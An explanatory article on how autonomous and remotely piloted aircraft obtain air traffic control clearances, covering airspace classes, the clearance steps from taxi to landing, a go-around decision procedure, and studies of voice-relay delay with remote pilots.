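# When an Autonomous Aircraft Must Get Clearance from Air Traffic Control

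## Clearances, controllers and remote pilots

Air traffic control is a service in which people on the ground keep aircraft apart and traffic moving. At certain points in a flight, a pilot must wait for a clearance from a controller, which is permission to proceed under stated conditions. The industry uses "autonomous" loosely for aircraft whose software carries out the taxi, take-off, cruise and landing with little or no human handling. These aircraft share airports and airspace with crewed aircraft and need the same clearances. On almost every autonomous flight today, a human pilot, not the software, requests the clearance from the cockpit or from a desk on the ground.

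### What a controller does

A controller is responsible for a runway, or a block of airspace called a sector, and all the traffic under control there. At a large airport, one controller directs taxiing aircraft, another handles the runways, and others in a radar room (often miles away) line up the arrivals and departures. The pilot changes radio frequency as the aircraft moves from one controller to the next. Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023) describes test flights around the interior of Alaska in June 2023, on which crews used between two and seven frequencies per route. Merlin, a Boston company that builds software to take over a pilot's tasks, wrote the report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and employs most of the country's controllers.

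The controller's main job is separation, which means keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. For flights under radar control, the usual minimum is 1,000 feet vertically or three to five nautical miles horizontally. Controllers can maintain separation because they see traffic that no single pilot sees. A pilot on approach may have a clear view ahead and still not know about an aircraft climbing underneath, or one already cleared to use the same runway. If pilots each decided alone where to turn, two sensible turns could bring their aircraft to the same place. A controller who has issued all the clearances can check each new request against the earlier ones.

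Controllers can separate only the aircraft they know about, and in much of the sky an aircraft may fly without calling anyone. Each controller also shares one radio frequency with all their traffic, and only one person can speak on it at a time. On twelve of the Alaska flights, Merlin's software picked up 4,102 radio utterances, of which 453 were addressed to Merlin's aircraft and 692 came from it. The rest, nearly three quarters, were between other people. Pilots who overhear such talk still learn roughly where other aircraft are.

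### Clearances and instructions

A clearance allows a pilot to do something, such as take off or land, while an instruction orders the pilot to act, for example to turn, climb or hold. If the pilot receives neither, the aircraft continues as last cleared, but it must wait for any clearance it still needs and may not pass its clearance limit, the point beyond which it needs a further clearance.

An instruction can sound much like a clearance. At Fairbanks, the only airport with a control tower on Merlin's Alaska routes, a controller told a pilot, "runway two zero right line up and wait traffic in your departure corridor". This instructed the pilot to enter the runway and stop there, and taking off required a separate clearance. A pilot who cannot safely comply with an instruction or a clearance answers "unable", and may legally deviate from either in an emergency.

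Most of the controllers' calls to Merlin's aircraft were more routine than that. Of the 453 calls, 116 concerned the altimeter setting, the next radio frequency or the code for the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft on the controller's radar display. Only 37 required a change of speed, height or direction, and nine were clearances to land.

### One exchange, step by step

The Fairbanks calls also show how a pilot and controller exchange requests and answers. The controller's words here come from Merlin's report, except where noted, and the pilot's are illustrative.

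Merlin's aircraft, a single-engine Cessna Caravan, was registered as N713CB. A pilot says this on the radio as "November Seven One Three Charlie Bravo", which the controller may shorten to "Three Charlie Bravo". Before calling, the pilot listens to a recorded broadcast of the weather and the runways in use. Each edition has a letter, which the pilot reports so the controller can tell whether the pilot has heard the latest. The pilot then asks to taxi: "Fairbanks Ground, Caravan Seven One Three Charlie Bravo, cargo ramp, information Kilo, ready to taxi."

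The controller checks the request against the other traffic and decides. Once, a controller got partway through the answer, said "correction", and began again with "runway two zero right at papa taxi via alpha". This meant the aircraft was to follow taxiway Alpha to the point where taxiway Papa meets runway 20 Right, and take off from there. The controller then asked the pilot to "verify you said you have kilo".

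The pilot next reads back the clearance, "Runway two zero right at Papa, taxi via Alpha, we have Kilo, Three Charlie Bravo," while the controller listens for mistakes. Suppose the pilot had said "two zero left". Fairbanks has parallel runways, and another controller did have to ask Merlin's crew "was that for uh two zero right or two zero left". The controller would reply "negative, runway two zero right" (standard wording, not a quotation from the report) and wait for a new readback. If the controller misses the mistake, the two continue with different plans without knowing it. For that reason, American guidance asks pilots to read back altitudes, headings and runways in particular, and controllers must obtain a readback of any instruction to stop short of a runway.

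### What each class of airspace demands

Controlled airspace is airspace where air traffic controllers provide services. It is divided into lettered classes, and the class determines what a pilot needs before entering. The requirements also depend on whether the flight is under instrument or visual flight rules. Under instrument flight rules, the pilot files a flight plan, flies by the instruments, and in controlled airspace follows a clearance that covers route and altitude. Under visual flight rules, the pilot stays out of cloud and mostly avoids other aircraft by watching for them.

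| Class | Where it lies | Visual flight needs | Instrument flight needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From 18,000 to about 60,000 feet | Not allowed | Clearance |
| B | Around the busiest airports | Clearance | Clearance |
| C | Around other busy airports, such as Albuquerque | Radio contact | Clearance |
| D | Around smaller airports with a control tower | Radio contact | Clearance |
| E | Most other controlled airspace | Nothing | Clearance |
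| G | Uncontrolled, mostly near the ground | Nothing | Nothing |

Radio contact is a less strict requirement than a clearance. A pilot approaching Class C airspace calls the controller and may enter once the controller answers with the aircraft's call sign, even if the rest of the answer is only "stand by". The pilot may not enter if the answer omits the call sign or the controller says to remain outside. The rules for each class vary somewhat between countries. Under the international scheme, which most of Europe follows, visual flights need a clearance for Classes C and D as well.

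Merlin's crews in Alaska had to fly around even harmless cloud because the company's operating rules allowed only visual flight. After Merlin added a feature for changing heading through its software, pilots used it an average of 14 times per flight over the next twelve flights. An instrument flight with a clearance could have gone through much of that cloud.

Visual flight is awkward for an uncrewed aircraft because nobody on board can look out of the window. Controllers sometimes rely on pilots to watch for other aircraft. One told Merlin's pilot to "maintain visual separation from the c one thirty as well", which made the pilot responsible for keeping the C-130, a large military transport, in sight and staying clear of it. A remote pilot is not there to see it. Detect-and-avoid equipment, which uses sensors and software to find other aircraft and help keep away from them, is supposed to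 make up for this.

The alternative is to fly under instrument rules and leave more of the separation to controllers. Reliable Robotics (2026), a Californian company, plans to fly its uncrewed Caravan this way in all classes of airspace, with a remote pilot responsible. This doesn't remove the problem altogether, because in Class E airspace a pilot flying under visual rules can cross the path of an instrument flight without having spoken to anyone.

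### Who is flying, and who can step in

Press reports use "autonomous" for arrangements that differ a good deal in who can take over and who talks to the controller.

In the most common arrangement, the automation flies and a pilot sits on board. On a typical Alaska flight, Merlin's pilot taxied to the runway, switched the system on and released the brakes. The software then took off, followed the route and landed. It completed 40 of 41 take-offs and 39 of 41 landings normally, and the crew took over for the other two landings because of crosswinds. The software also transcribed the controllers' calls and could act on some of them, but only the pilot replied to them. Reliable Robotics plans to sell this arrangement first. According to *Gli ex ingegneri di SpaceX che sviluppano gli aerei senza pilota* (2026), a profile of the company by the Italian news agency AGI, a pilot will at first supervise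 from the cockpit through a touchscreen while the system starts the engine, taxis, takes off and lands.

In another arrangement, a remote pilot supervises from the ground through a control link, the data connection that carries commands up and flight information down. The cockpit may be empty. Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan this way from Hollister, California, in November 2023. The flight lasted about twelve minutes. According to FreightWaves' *Reliable Robotics achieves milestone for uncrewed cargo flight*, the company commanded it from its headquarters 50 miles away. In this arrangement, the remote pilot asks for a clearance, the controller decides whether to give it, and the software flies it once the remote pilot has accepted it.

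In the strict legal sense, an autonomous flight is one in which no remote pilot can intervene. Joby Aviation, an American air-taxi developer, and Reliable Robotics don't fly their Caravans this way. Merlin aims closer to this, and its report describes a system that would sit entirely on board and replace the pilot's functions without any remote operation. Its Alaska flights also had a ground station, but it could only monitor the aircraft, not send commands.

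### Joby across the United States

In September 2026 Joby flew a converted Caravan from Concord, California, to the Outer Banks of North Carolina. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) reports that the aircraft covered 3,199 miles and taxied, took off, navigated and landed autonomously. It rerouted around thunderstorms and stopped at airports including Phoenix Deer Valley, one of the country's busiest for small aircraft.

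A safety pilot was on board but made no control inputs. The aircraft flew on an FAA experimental certificate, and *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the agency's rules required the pilot to be there. Joby supervised the flight from two sites on the ground, its own Californian base and Shaw, an Air Force base in South Carolina. At the furthest point, 2,323 miles separated the aircraft from the people supervising it.

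The person on the ground had the larger role. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) explains that a remote pilot serves as pilot in command (the pilot with final responsibility for the flight), updates the flight plan and talks to controllers over the aircraft's standard radios. Case's *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight* describes the crossing the same way. So controllers along the route talked to a person on the usual frequency.

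In the claim of a first, "zero control inputs" refers only to the person in the cockpit and excludes whatever the remote pilot did to the flight plan and said on the radio. The crossing is decent evidence that the software can handle an aircraft at unfamiliar airports, but not that it can obtain a clearance, because a human did that.

### Reliable Robotics at Albuquerque

Reliable Robotics began flights at Albuquerque International Sunport in October 2026 under a federal pilot programme that lets companies fly new kinds of aircraft to collect data for the FAA before certification. The airport suits the purpose because it handles both military and civilian traffic and, according to *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026), lies in Class C airspace. The company's airline subsidiary hopes to run autonomous cargo flights from there to Santa Fe and to Durango,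 Colorado.

Who was on board is less clear than in Joby's case. The system flies under a remote pilot's supervision, but AVweb, an aviation news site, reported that the FAA did not specify whether the aircraft also carried a safety pilot. The announcement also left unclear who spoke to the controllers. It was probably someone on the ground, because AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) describes Reliable's system as keeping the autopilot engaged throughout the flight and leaving radio calls to a ground operator.

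Routine service without a pilot on board is still some way off. AGI reports that Reliable's chief executive, Robert Rose, expects approval of the company's first automated system within 18 to 24 months and thinks permission to fly with nobody aboard will take at least three years. The FAA has not committed to that timeline.

### Has anyone flown with no human on the radio?

Software apparently does not routinely handle clearances on its own for aircraft larger than small drones. There seems to be no public account of an ordinary flight through controlled airspace in which software alone asked a working controller for clearance, read it back and acted on it. Many small drones do fly low in controlled airspace without any radio conversation, on permission that their pilots obtain digitally beforehand.

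Merlin is the company working most openly on automating radio communication with controllers. In 2026 a reporter flew in its Caravan over Rhode Island for CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*. The software interpreted spoken instructions and replied by radio in a synthetic female voice. The controller was a mock one, and the aircraft turned to its new course only after the test pilot on board said "Authorize". In August 2026 Merlin announced that New Zealand's aviation authority had accepted the testing evidence for its automated communication system. AIN places this acceptance one stage short of final compliance.

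The nearest real case was an emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. Garmin's Autoland, which can take over and land an aircraft when its pilot cannot, landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. A computer-generated voice made the radio calls. According to Gate Checked's blog post *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue*, it reported "pilot incapacitation" and announced an "emergency autolanding, 19 minutes from runway 30R".

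The report of incapacitation was wrong. The operator later said in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the crew were conscious and had chosen to leave the system engaged. Two people on board could therefore have used the radio throughout.

The automated voice also announced a landing without requesting clearance, and the controllers arranged other traffic around it. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) quotes the tower telling another pilot to "remain outside of the Class Delta" because "we're gonna have to sterilize the airspace". Controllers can empty the airspace for one aircraft in distress, but they could not do it for every cargo flight into Albuquerque.

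## Which steps of a flight need a clearance, from taxi to landing

Unless a flight is in distress, its pilot needs permission at several points between one parking ramp and the next so that the flight fits in with other traffic. In the United States, part 91 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets most of these points, and the government publishes the current text online as the eCFR. Most other countries base their rules on the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

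Part 91 applies to people, mainly the pilot in command, who on an uncrewed flight is the remote pilot. At each step below, the remote pilot requests clearance, the controller decides whether to grant it, and the software only flies the aircraft as cleared.

Section 91.129 requires an appropriate clearance to use a runway or taxiway, take off or land at any airport with a working control tower.

| Step | What the pilot needs | US rule | Where the aircraft waits |
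|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi out | Taxi clearance | 91.129(i) | On the ramp |
| Cross a runway | A clearance for that runway | 91.129(i) | Behind the painted holding line |
| Take off | Take-off clearance, plus a route clearance for instrument flights | 91.129(i), 91.173 | Short of the runway, or lined up on it if instructed |
| Enter Class A or B | Clearance | 91.135, 91.131 | Outside |
| Enter Class C or D on a visual flight | Radio contact | 91.130, 91.129 | Outside |
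| Change a cleared route or altitude | Amended clearance | 91.123 | On the last cleared route and altitude |
| Pass the clearance limit | Further clearance | 91.123 | In a holding pattern at the limit |
| Fly an instrument approach | Approach clearance | 91.123, 91.173 | On the last clearance, holding if necessary |
| Land | Landing clearance | 91.129(i) | Nowhere: it goes around |
| Taxi to parking | Taxi clearance | 91.129(i) | Just past the runway's holding line |

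### From the ramp to the runway

At a towered airport, the pilot of an instrument flight normally gets the route clearance before taxiing, but this clearance does not permit the aircraft to move. The controller reads it in the order set by the FAA's *Clearances*, part of the handbook American controllers use: aircraft identification, clearance limit, departure procedure, route and altitudes.

On the ramp, the pilot can usually move without asking the tower. The tower's authority begins at the taxiways and runways, which the FAA's *Airport Operations*, a section of its manual for pilots, calls the movement area. Controllers avoid the word "cleared" when they approve taxiing, so that nobody mistakes the approval for a take-off clearance. Software that recognized clearances only by the word "cleared" would therefore miss a taxi clearance.

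An aircraft taxiing to its take-off runway needs a separate clearance for each runway it crosses. The FAA's *Operations in Class D airspace* (2022) preserves the 2007 wording of the American rule, under which a clearance to "taxi to" the assigned take-off runway also let the pilot cross every other runway on the route. The current wording, last amended in 2012, removes that permission, and controllers now name each runway the aircraft may cross. ICAO's procedures also require an explicit clearance for each crossing. This suits automation because a program no longer has to work out which crossings a short phrase implies.

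A runway clearance applies only to the runway it names. In 2006 the crew of Comair flight 5191 had clearance to taxi to runway 22 at Lexington, Kentucky, but started their takeoff on runway 26, which was shorter and unlit. The aircraft overran the runway, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) uses the accident to show that a monitor cannot detect such a mistake from a transcript of the radio calls alone. The monitor must also compare the runway the controller authorised with the runway the aircraft is on.

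### Climb, cruise and the clearance limit

An instrument clearance covers the classes of airspace along its route, so the remote pilot does not have to ask again at each boundary. On a visual flight, the pilot must meet the entry requirements at each boundary. A Class B clearance must come from the facility in charge of that area, not from a neighbouring one.

Under section 91.123, a pilot may deviate from a clearance only after obtaining an amended one, in an emergency, or in response to a resolution advisory, a last-moment order from an on-board collision avoidance system. The section also lets a pilot in good weather outside Class A airspace cancel the instrument flight plan and continue under visual rules. The eCFR's *Course to be flown* requires instrument flights in controlled airspace to follow the centreline of the airway or the direct line between route points, though they may manoeuvre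 to pass well clear of other traffic.

This limits what an automated route planner can do alone. Joby's software took its aircraft around thunderstorms on the way across the United States. On an instrument flight in controlled airspace, the remote pilot must request such a detour from the controller and receive an amended clearance before the aircraft flies it.

The planner also has to keep an accurate record of what the controller has approved, because the terms can change in ways that are easy to miss. The FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* explains that in a descent "at pilot's discretion", the pilot may choose when to start down and where to level off, but may not climb back to an altitude the aircraft has left. An earlier restriction, such as crossing a certain point above 8,000 feet, lapses if the controller issues a new altitude without repeating it.

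The clearance limit is usually the destination airport, but a controller may choose a point on the route if they cannot yet fit the flight in beyond it. According to the online reference article *ATC Clearance*, the limit for a flight with several stops is normally the first stop, and each later leg needs a new clearance.

When an aircraft is approaching a clearance limit on its route and no delay is likely, the controller should clear it onward at least five minutes before it arrives. If no further clearance has come three minutes before the limit, the pilot starts slowing to holding speed. If the aircraft reaches the limit without one, it enters a holding pattern, a repeated oval course at one altitude, and the pilot reports the time and altitude. A controller who expects a delay also tells the pilot when to expect further clearance.

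A pilot who cannot reach the controller, perhaps because a stuck microphone is blocking the frequency, still holds at the clearance limit in a standard pattern on the course the aircraft arrived on. Controllers keep the aircraft's altitude at the limit free of other instrument traffic, so it can wait there without a new clearance.

### Survey runs, cargo drops and restricted areas

A restricted area is airspace set aside for activity that may endanger passing aircraft, such as artillery practice. The eCFR's *Special Use Airspace* requires a pilot to get advance permission from the agency using the area, often a military command, or from the FAA facility that controls it. The facility can let traffic through only as its agreement with the using agency allows. Only the using agency can authorise entry to a prohibited area. A controller may therefore be unable to approve a route through one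 of these areas even if they have no objection to it.

Part 91 has no special clearance for survey runs, so the general rules apply. A mapping aircraft flies long parallel lines and turns around at the end of each one. On an instrument flight in controlled airspace, every turn would take it off its cleared course, so it makes sense for the pilot to agree with the controller beforehand on an area and a band of altitudes. A visual flight could do the same work in Class E without a clearance.

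For cargo dropped by parachute, part 105 of the same regulations requires a controller's authorisation in Classes A to D, and at least an hour's notice to controllers in Classes E and G. If the cargo falls without a parachute, part 91 forbids the pilot to create a hazard but does not require clearance for the release, though the descent to drop height may still need it. Small drones, whose pilots get their permission beforehand, fall under a separate regulation.

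### An approach clearance does not permit a landing

An instrument approach is a published path of headings and descending altitudes towards a runway. The FAA's glossary, as reproduced in 123ATC's *Cleared (Type of) Approach*, defines an approach clearance as authorisation to fly one such procedure. The aircraft needs a separate landing clearance to use the runway.

Different controllers usually issue the approach clearance and the landing clearance. A radar controller may clear an aircraft for its approach while it is still ten miles or more from the runway. That clearance doesn't reserve the runway, and over the next few minutes the tower controller may have departures to release or another arrival still slowing down on the runway. According to the pilots' manual, as quoted in Angle of Attack's *Landing Priority*, towers handle aircraft first come, first served, regardless of their flight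 plans, but may change the order for safety.

Under the FAA's *Arrival Procedures and Separation*, a controller who clears an aircraft to land must make sure that it doesn't cross the threshold, the start of the landing runway, until the aircraft ahead has landed and left the runway. In daylight, a controller who can judge the distance from landmarks may let a light single-engine aircraft land behind another light propeller aircraft that is still on the runway but at least 3,000 feet beyond the threshold. For a light twin-engine aircraft landing behind similar traffic, the minimum is 4,500 feet.

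American controllers may clear a second aircraft to land while the first is still in the air, if they can see both and judge that the required spacing will exist when the second crosses the threshold. Under ICAO's stricter procedures, the controller must wait until the first aircraft has crossed the threshold. Under either rule, a remote pilot can hold a valid landing clearance while another aircraft is on the runway. Because the clearance relies on the controller's prediction of the spacing, someone has to keep checking that the prediction holds.

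### Why an aircraft without a landing clearance goes around

An aircraft that lacks a taxi clearance can stop, and one at its clearance limit can circle. An aircraft close to the ground on final approach can't safely do either. Section 91.129 forbids landing without a clearance, so the pilot has to go around, which means abandoning the approach, adding power and climbing away.

The FAA's *Approach Clearance Procedures* states that an approach clearance automatically authorises the missed approach (the published climb-out path for that procedure), and that the pilot follows it unless the controller gives other instructions. A remote pilot, or software following the remote pilot's settings, can therefore start the climb even when the frequency is blocked. Visual flights have no such published path and normally continue straight ahead and take instructions from the tower.

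Weather can force the same manoeuvre even after the tower has cleared the landing. Under section 91.175, a pilot on an ordinary instrument approach may not continue below a set height without clearly seeing the runway, its lights or certain related markings. A remote pilot needs some approved substitute for that view.

Controllers have reason not to cause a go-around lightly, because it uses fuel and time and gives them another aircraft to fit back into the queue. The FAA tells them not to withhold a landing clearance indefinitely even from a pilot who seems to have broken a rule, because an emergency may be the reason. A tower can clear an aircraft whose radio has failed to land by shining a steady green light at it. Uncrewed aircraft that lose their control link follow a plan agreed beforehand.

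After touchdown, the aircraft should leave the runway without delay at the first available taxiway, or at the one the tower names. It may not turn onto another runway without authorisation. The whole aircraft must pass the holding line, even if its nose sticks out into a neighbouring taxiway, and then stop. The remote pilot changes to the ground frequency when the tower says to, and asks for the route to parking.

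### The decision procedure

These rules reduce to a few steps that a remote pilot, or software on the remote pilot's behalf, can run through before each new action:

1. Identify the next action, for example crossing runway 20 Left, leaving 9,000 feet or landing.
2. Check whether the current clearance covers it. If it does, and the way is safe, go ahead.
3. If it doesn't, ask early enough for an answer to arrive before the aircraft reaches the point.
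4. Check the answer. It must be meant for this aircraft and cover this action, and the pilot must have understood it and read back the essential parts. Silence, "stand by" and another aircraft's clearance do not count. If anything is unclear, ask again.
5. If no valid answer has come by the last point at which the aircraft can safely wait or turn away, take the default. On the ground, hold short. En route, keep to the last clearance and hold at its limit. On final approach, go around.

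An emergency or a resolution advisory overrides the procedure, and the pilot then tells the controller about any deviation as soon as possible.

Software can easily handle steps 1, 2 and 5 if its record of the clearance is right. Steps 3 and 4 still fall to the remote pilot. The defaults need no new permission, so the aircraft can use them when nobody is answering. A taxiing aircraft that stops at a holding line is still within its taxi clearance, the controller keeps the altitude at a clearance limit free of other traffic, and the approach clearance already includes the missed approach. The defaults use fuel, though, so an aircraft can't hold or go around forever.

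Luvini and colleagues express the central rule in formal logic as ¬α W β, where α is an action such as entering a runway, β is the authorisation, ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". The aircraft must not take the action until it is authorised. "Weak" means that the authorisation need never come, so an aircraft that waits at the holding line all day breaks no rule. The formula does not account for a controller cancelling a clearance, so their system separately tracks whether each authorisation is still active.

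The system monitors radio calls and aircraft movements and flags violations, but does not fly aircraft. Its logic gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 synthetic situations. On real traffic, the complete system scored 0.85 against violations marked by human reviewers, where 1 would mean it caught them all and raised no false alarms. That score also depends on transcribing the radio and working out who was speaking to whom, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Writing the rule as code seems easier than interpreting the radio calls.

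### Ten miles out, behind a slower aircraft

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft is ten nautical miles from a towered airport, flying straight towards the runway at 120 knots. Four miles ahead, a small training aircraft is approaching the same runway at 80 knots. Both are on instrument flight plans, and there is no wind.

If nobody acts, the trainer reaches the threshold after four and a half minutes and the cargo aircraft arrives 30 seconds later, when the trainer is probably still on the runway. The controller would have a problem much sooner, because the gap shrinks to three miles, the minimum radar separation near the antenna, after 90 seconds.

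The approach controller therefore asks the cargo aircraft to slow to 90 knots, and the remote pilot agrees. We assume for simplicity that the aircraft slows at once.

| Time (min:sec) | Cargo aircraft, miles to runway | Trainer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 10 | 6 miles out | The approach controller slows the cargo aircraft and clears it for the approach. The remote pilot reads this back and the software flies it. |
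| 2:00 | 7 | 3.3 miles out | The remote pilot calls the tower. The tower controller replies "continue", which is not a landing clearance. |
| 4:30 | 3.25 | Crosses the threshold | The tower controller watches the trainer slow down. |
| 5:30 | 1.75 | Leaves the runway | The tower controller clears the cargo aircraft to land, and the remote pilot reads it back. |
| 6:00 | 1 | Taxiing | The cargo aircraft reaches its decision point with a clearance and continues. |
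| 6:40 | 0 | Taxiing | The cargo aircraft crosses the threshold. |

Suppose the trainer bursts a tyre and stops on the runway 2,000 feet past the threshold. The controller would need it to be at least 3,000 feet past, so does not clear the cargo aircraft to land. At 6:00 the cargo aircraft is a mile out and about 320 feet above the runway. The remote pilot commands a go-around, or the software begins one because the remote pilot has entered no landing clearance, and the aircraft climbs away along the missed approach.

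Part 91 sets no distance for this decision, so the one-mile point is the operator's choice. At 90 knots, one mile leaves 40 seconds, enough for a short exchange with the tower. A quarter of a mile would leave ten seconds, too few for a call, a reply and a readback. A two-mile point would be more cautious, but the cargo aircraft would go around at 5:20, ten seconds before the tower cleared it to land.

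An American tower controller could also have avoided the wait by clearing the cargo aircraft at 2:00, expecting the trainer to be gone in time. This would be normal, but the aircraft would then land if it heard nothing more, whereas without a clearance it would go around. If the trainer then burst its tyre, the controller would have to cancel the clearance and the remote pilot would have to hear the cancellation, or else see the obstruction through the aircraft's sensors. A pilot in the cockpit could look out at the runway. An operator of uncrewed aircraft therefore has good reason to want a late clearance, or at least a second check of the runway at the decision point.

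### An airport without a tower

Only about 500 of the roughly 5,000 public airports in the United States have a control tower. At the others, the requirement in section 91.129 for a taxi, take-off or landing clearance does not apply. Pilots choose a runway, normally make left turns, and announce their positions on a shared frequency.

Instrument flights still need clearance to begin the approach, from a controller who may be a hundred miles away. Where radar spacing isn't possible, the controller usually clears one aircraft at a time, and the next must wait until the one ahead has landed or its pilot has cancelled the instrument flight plan. The aviation magazine Flying therefore urges pilots to cancel as soon as they safely can.

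Even this help ends before the aircraft reaches the runway. At Paynesville, Minnesota, according to *Flying*, controlled airspace begins 700 feet above the ground, but one instrument approach leads down to 200 feet. An aircraft therefore flies the last 500 feet of that descent in uncontrolled airspace.

If the cargo aircraft and the trainer are both landing at such an airport, with the trainer flying under visual rules, no controller slows the faster aircraft or watches the runway. The trainer has the right of way because it is ahead and lower. Its pilot may announce its position but may have no radio, so a quiet frequency is poor evidence that the runway is empty. The remote pilot has to find the trainer with detect-and-avoid equipment, decide how far to slow down, and check that the runway is clear before landing.

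In the fourth step of the procedure, the remote pilot therefore looks for evidence that the runway is clear, whereas at a towered airport he or she would wait for an answer. In both cases, the cargo aircraft goes around if the remote pilot can't confirm that the trainer has left the runway. Here, the remote pilot also announces the go-around on the shared frequency.

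## How an aircraft with no pilot on board hears and answers a controller

Controllers talk to aircraft over very high frequency (VHF) radio, which travels roughly in a straight line and fades beyond the horizon. A remote pilot may be hundreds of miles from the aircraft and out of the controller's radio range, so the aircraft relays the conversation. When the remote pilot announces a go-around, for example, the words go first to the aircraft and then out from its own radio. The controller needs no new equipment, and the remote pilot hears the other traffic on the frequency as a pilot on board would.

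### From the controller's microphone to the flight path

Suppose a controller tells an uncrewed cargo aircraft to "turn left heading two seven zero", which is due west. The voice steps below follow *Unmanned Aircraft Systems’ Use of Command and Control (C2) Link Relay*, AURA Network Systems' report on tests it carried out for the FAA. The company runs a radio network for uncrewed aircraft.

1. The controller speaks, and a transmitter on the ground broadcasts the words on VHF.
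2. The aircraft's VHF radio picks them up, and a converter on board turns the sound into packets of data.
3. The control link carries the packets to a radio site on the ground, or up to a satellite and down again. A ground network takes them to the remote pilot's station, which turns them back into sound.
4. The remote pilot decides whether the aircraft can safely comply, and reads the instruction back.
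5. The readback takes the same route in reverse. The aircraft's VHF radio transmits it to the controller, who checks it.
6. The remote pilot types or clicks the new heading. The control link carries the command up to the aircraft, and the autopilot turns left.

The controller chooses the heading and the remote pilot accepts it. The software only relays voices between them and then flies the heading the remote pilot entered. Some remote pilots enter the heading while still reading it back, which saves a few seconds, but if they misheard it, the wrong heading is already on its way to the autopilot when the controller says "negative".

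Each step adds delay. *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay*, a 2022 NASA paper by Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, collected estimates for the whole path. RTCA, the American body that writes many avionics standards, expected the control link to add 226 milliseconds (ms) each way over ground radio and 720 ms over a geostationary satellite. Such a satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so the trip there and back takes a quarter of a second even at the speed of light. The rest of the path, mostly the FAA's voice equipment, adds around 175 ms. The total one-way delay is about 400 ms by ground radio and 900 ms by satellite, and it can be longer if the satellite signal takes an indirect route on the ground.

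The FAA allows its voice system at most 350 ms of delay between controller and pilot. Radio transmission through the air and the equipment on board add another 40 ms, so engineers usually quote the limit as 390 ms. By these estimates, even a ground link would slightly exceed this limit.

These delays seem small beside human reaction time. Pilots in the cockpit take 3.3 seconds on average to begin answering a controller's turn instruction, according to a 1993 study by Cardosi that the NASA team cites. An aircraft flying at 190 knots covers about 320 feet a second, so even four extra seconds add only about 1,300 feet, far less than the five nautical miles controllers normally keep between aircraft on long-distance routes. The last step, from the remote pilot's click to the turn, adds one more trip over the control link plus the time spent typing. In an earlier simulation, Vu and colleagues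 delayed the execution of commands by 1.5 or 5 seconds, and controllers still rated every condition acceptable. However, they were handling only one uncrewed aircraft, and it flew at a slow 110 knots.

### Why a short delay blocks the frequency

Network delay disrupts turn-taking on the frequency. The remote pilot hears other calls a moment late, and everyone else hears the remote pilot a moment late, whereas everyone hears the same silence when a pilot in the cockpit is slow to answer. As a result, two people start talking at once more often. Pilots call this a step-on, and it can make one or both calls unintelligible.

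Suppose the one-way delay is *d*. A remote pilot who hears silence and starts to speak is hearing the frequency as it was *d* ago, and the call will not reach the others until *d* from now. Anyone who starts talking during that 2*d* window will collide with the call, even though neither speaker has done anything wrong. A longer delay widens the window and so increases the risk. The controller also waits an extra 2*d* for an answer, because both the question and the reply are delayed.

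| One-way delay | Typical cause | Controller's wait for a reply to begin | Window for a step-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Pilot on board | 3.3 s | Close to zero |
| 400 ms | Ground radio link | 4.1 s | 0.8 s |
| 900 ms | Satellite link | 5.1 s | 1.8 s |
| 2,000 ms | Long satellite route | 7.3 s | 4.0 s |

Someone will often transmit during a four-second window on a busy frequency, where pilots wait for a gap before speaking, but seldom on a quiet one.

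People often fail to recognize that a delay on the line is disrupting their conversation. In the 1960s, Riesz and Klemmer at Bell Telephone Laboratories added satellite-length delays to the phone lines of the laboratories' administrative staff. The staff mostly did not notice, and when a call went badly they tended to blame the other person for being inattentive or interrupting.

### NASA's simulation with controllers and remote pilots

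The FAA's 350 ms ceiling comes from a 2003 simulation in which Sollenberger and colleagues delayed communications with every aircraft in the sector. It was less clear whether the ceiling mattered when communications with only one aircraft were delayed. In 2015, Comstock and colleagues delayed communications with a single uncrewed aircraft by up to 1,800 ms and found no effect on the controllers' workload, but the controllers said the delay would have been disruptive in denser traffic. Hayashi and colleagues designed their experiment to test that claim.

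The study took place at NASA's Ames Research Center in August and September 2021. Eight retired controllers, all formerly of the Oakland centre, each worked with one remote pilot. Six of the remote pilots flew uncrewed aircraft for the military, and the other two were civilian pilots. The controller in each pair handled a real Oakland sector that feeds the San Francisco Bay airports. NASA01, a simulated uncrewed cargo aircraft about the size of an ATR 42 regional turboprop, flew through the sector, bound for the untowered airport at Ukiah, 96 nautical miles away.

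Each pair flew six 45-minute runs, one for every combination of three delays (400, 900 and 2,000 ms) and two traffic levels, for a total of 48 runs. Heavy traffic meant 16 to 22 other aircraft in the sector at once, or 110% of the level at which the FAA's system alerts staff that a sector may be overloaded. Light traffic meant 8 to 12. The participants knew that NASA01 had a voice delay but not how long it was.

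The longest delay increased step-ons in both light and heavy traffic. Runs at 2,000 ms averaged 1.75 more step-ons involving the remote pilot than runs at 400 ms. Step-ons between other people did not increase.

Delay changed the controllers' opinions only when the longest delay coincided with heavy traffic. In those runs their workload rose, they became less willing to take on another uncrewed aircraft with the same delay, and they were more likely to call the delay disruptive. Six of the eight said they had changed how they talked to the crewed flights. Some gave NASA01 priority and made the crewed flights wait, while other controllers ignored NASA01 when they were busy. Heavy traffic alone lowered the ratings somewhat, but adding 400 or 900 ms of delay made no detectable further difference.

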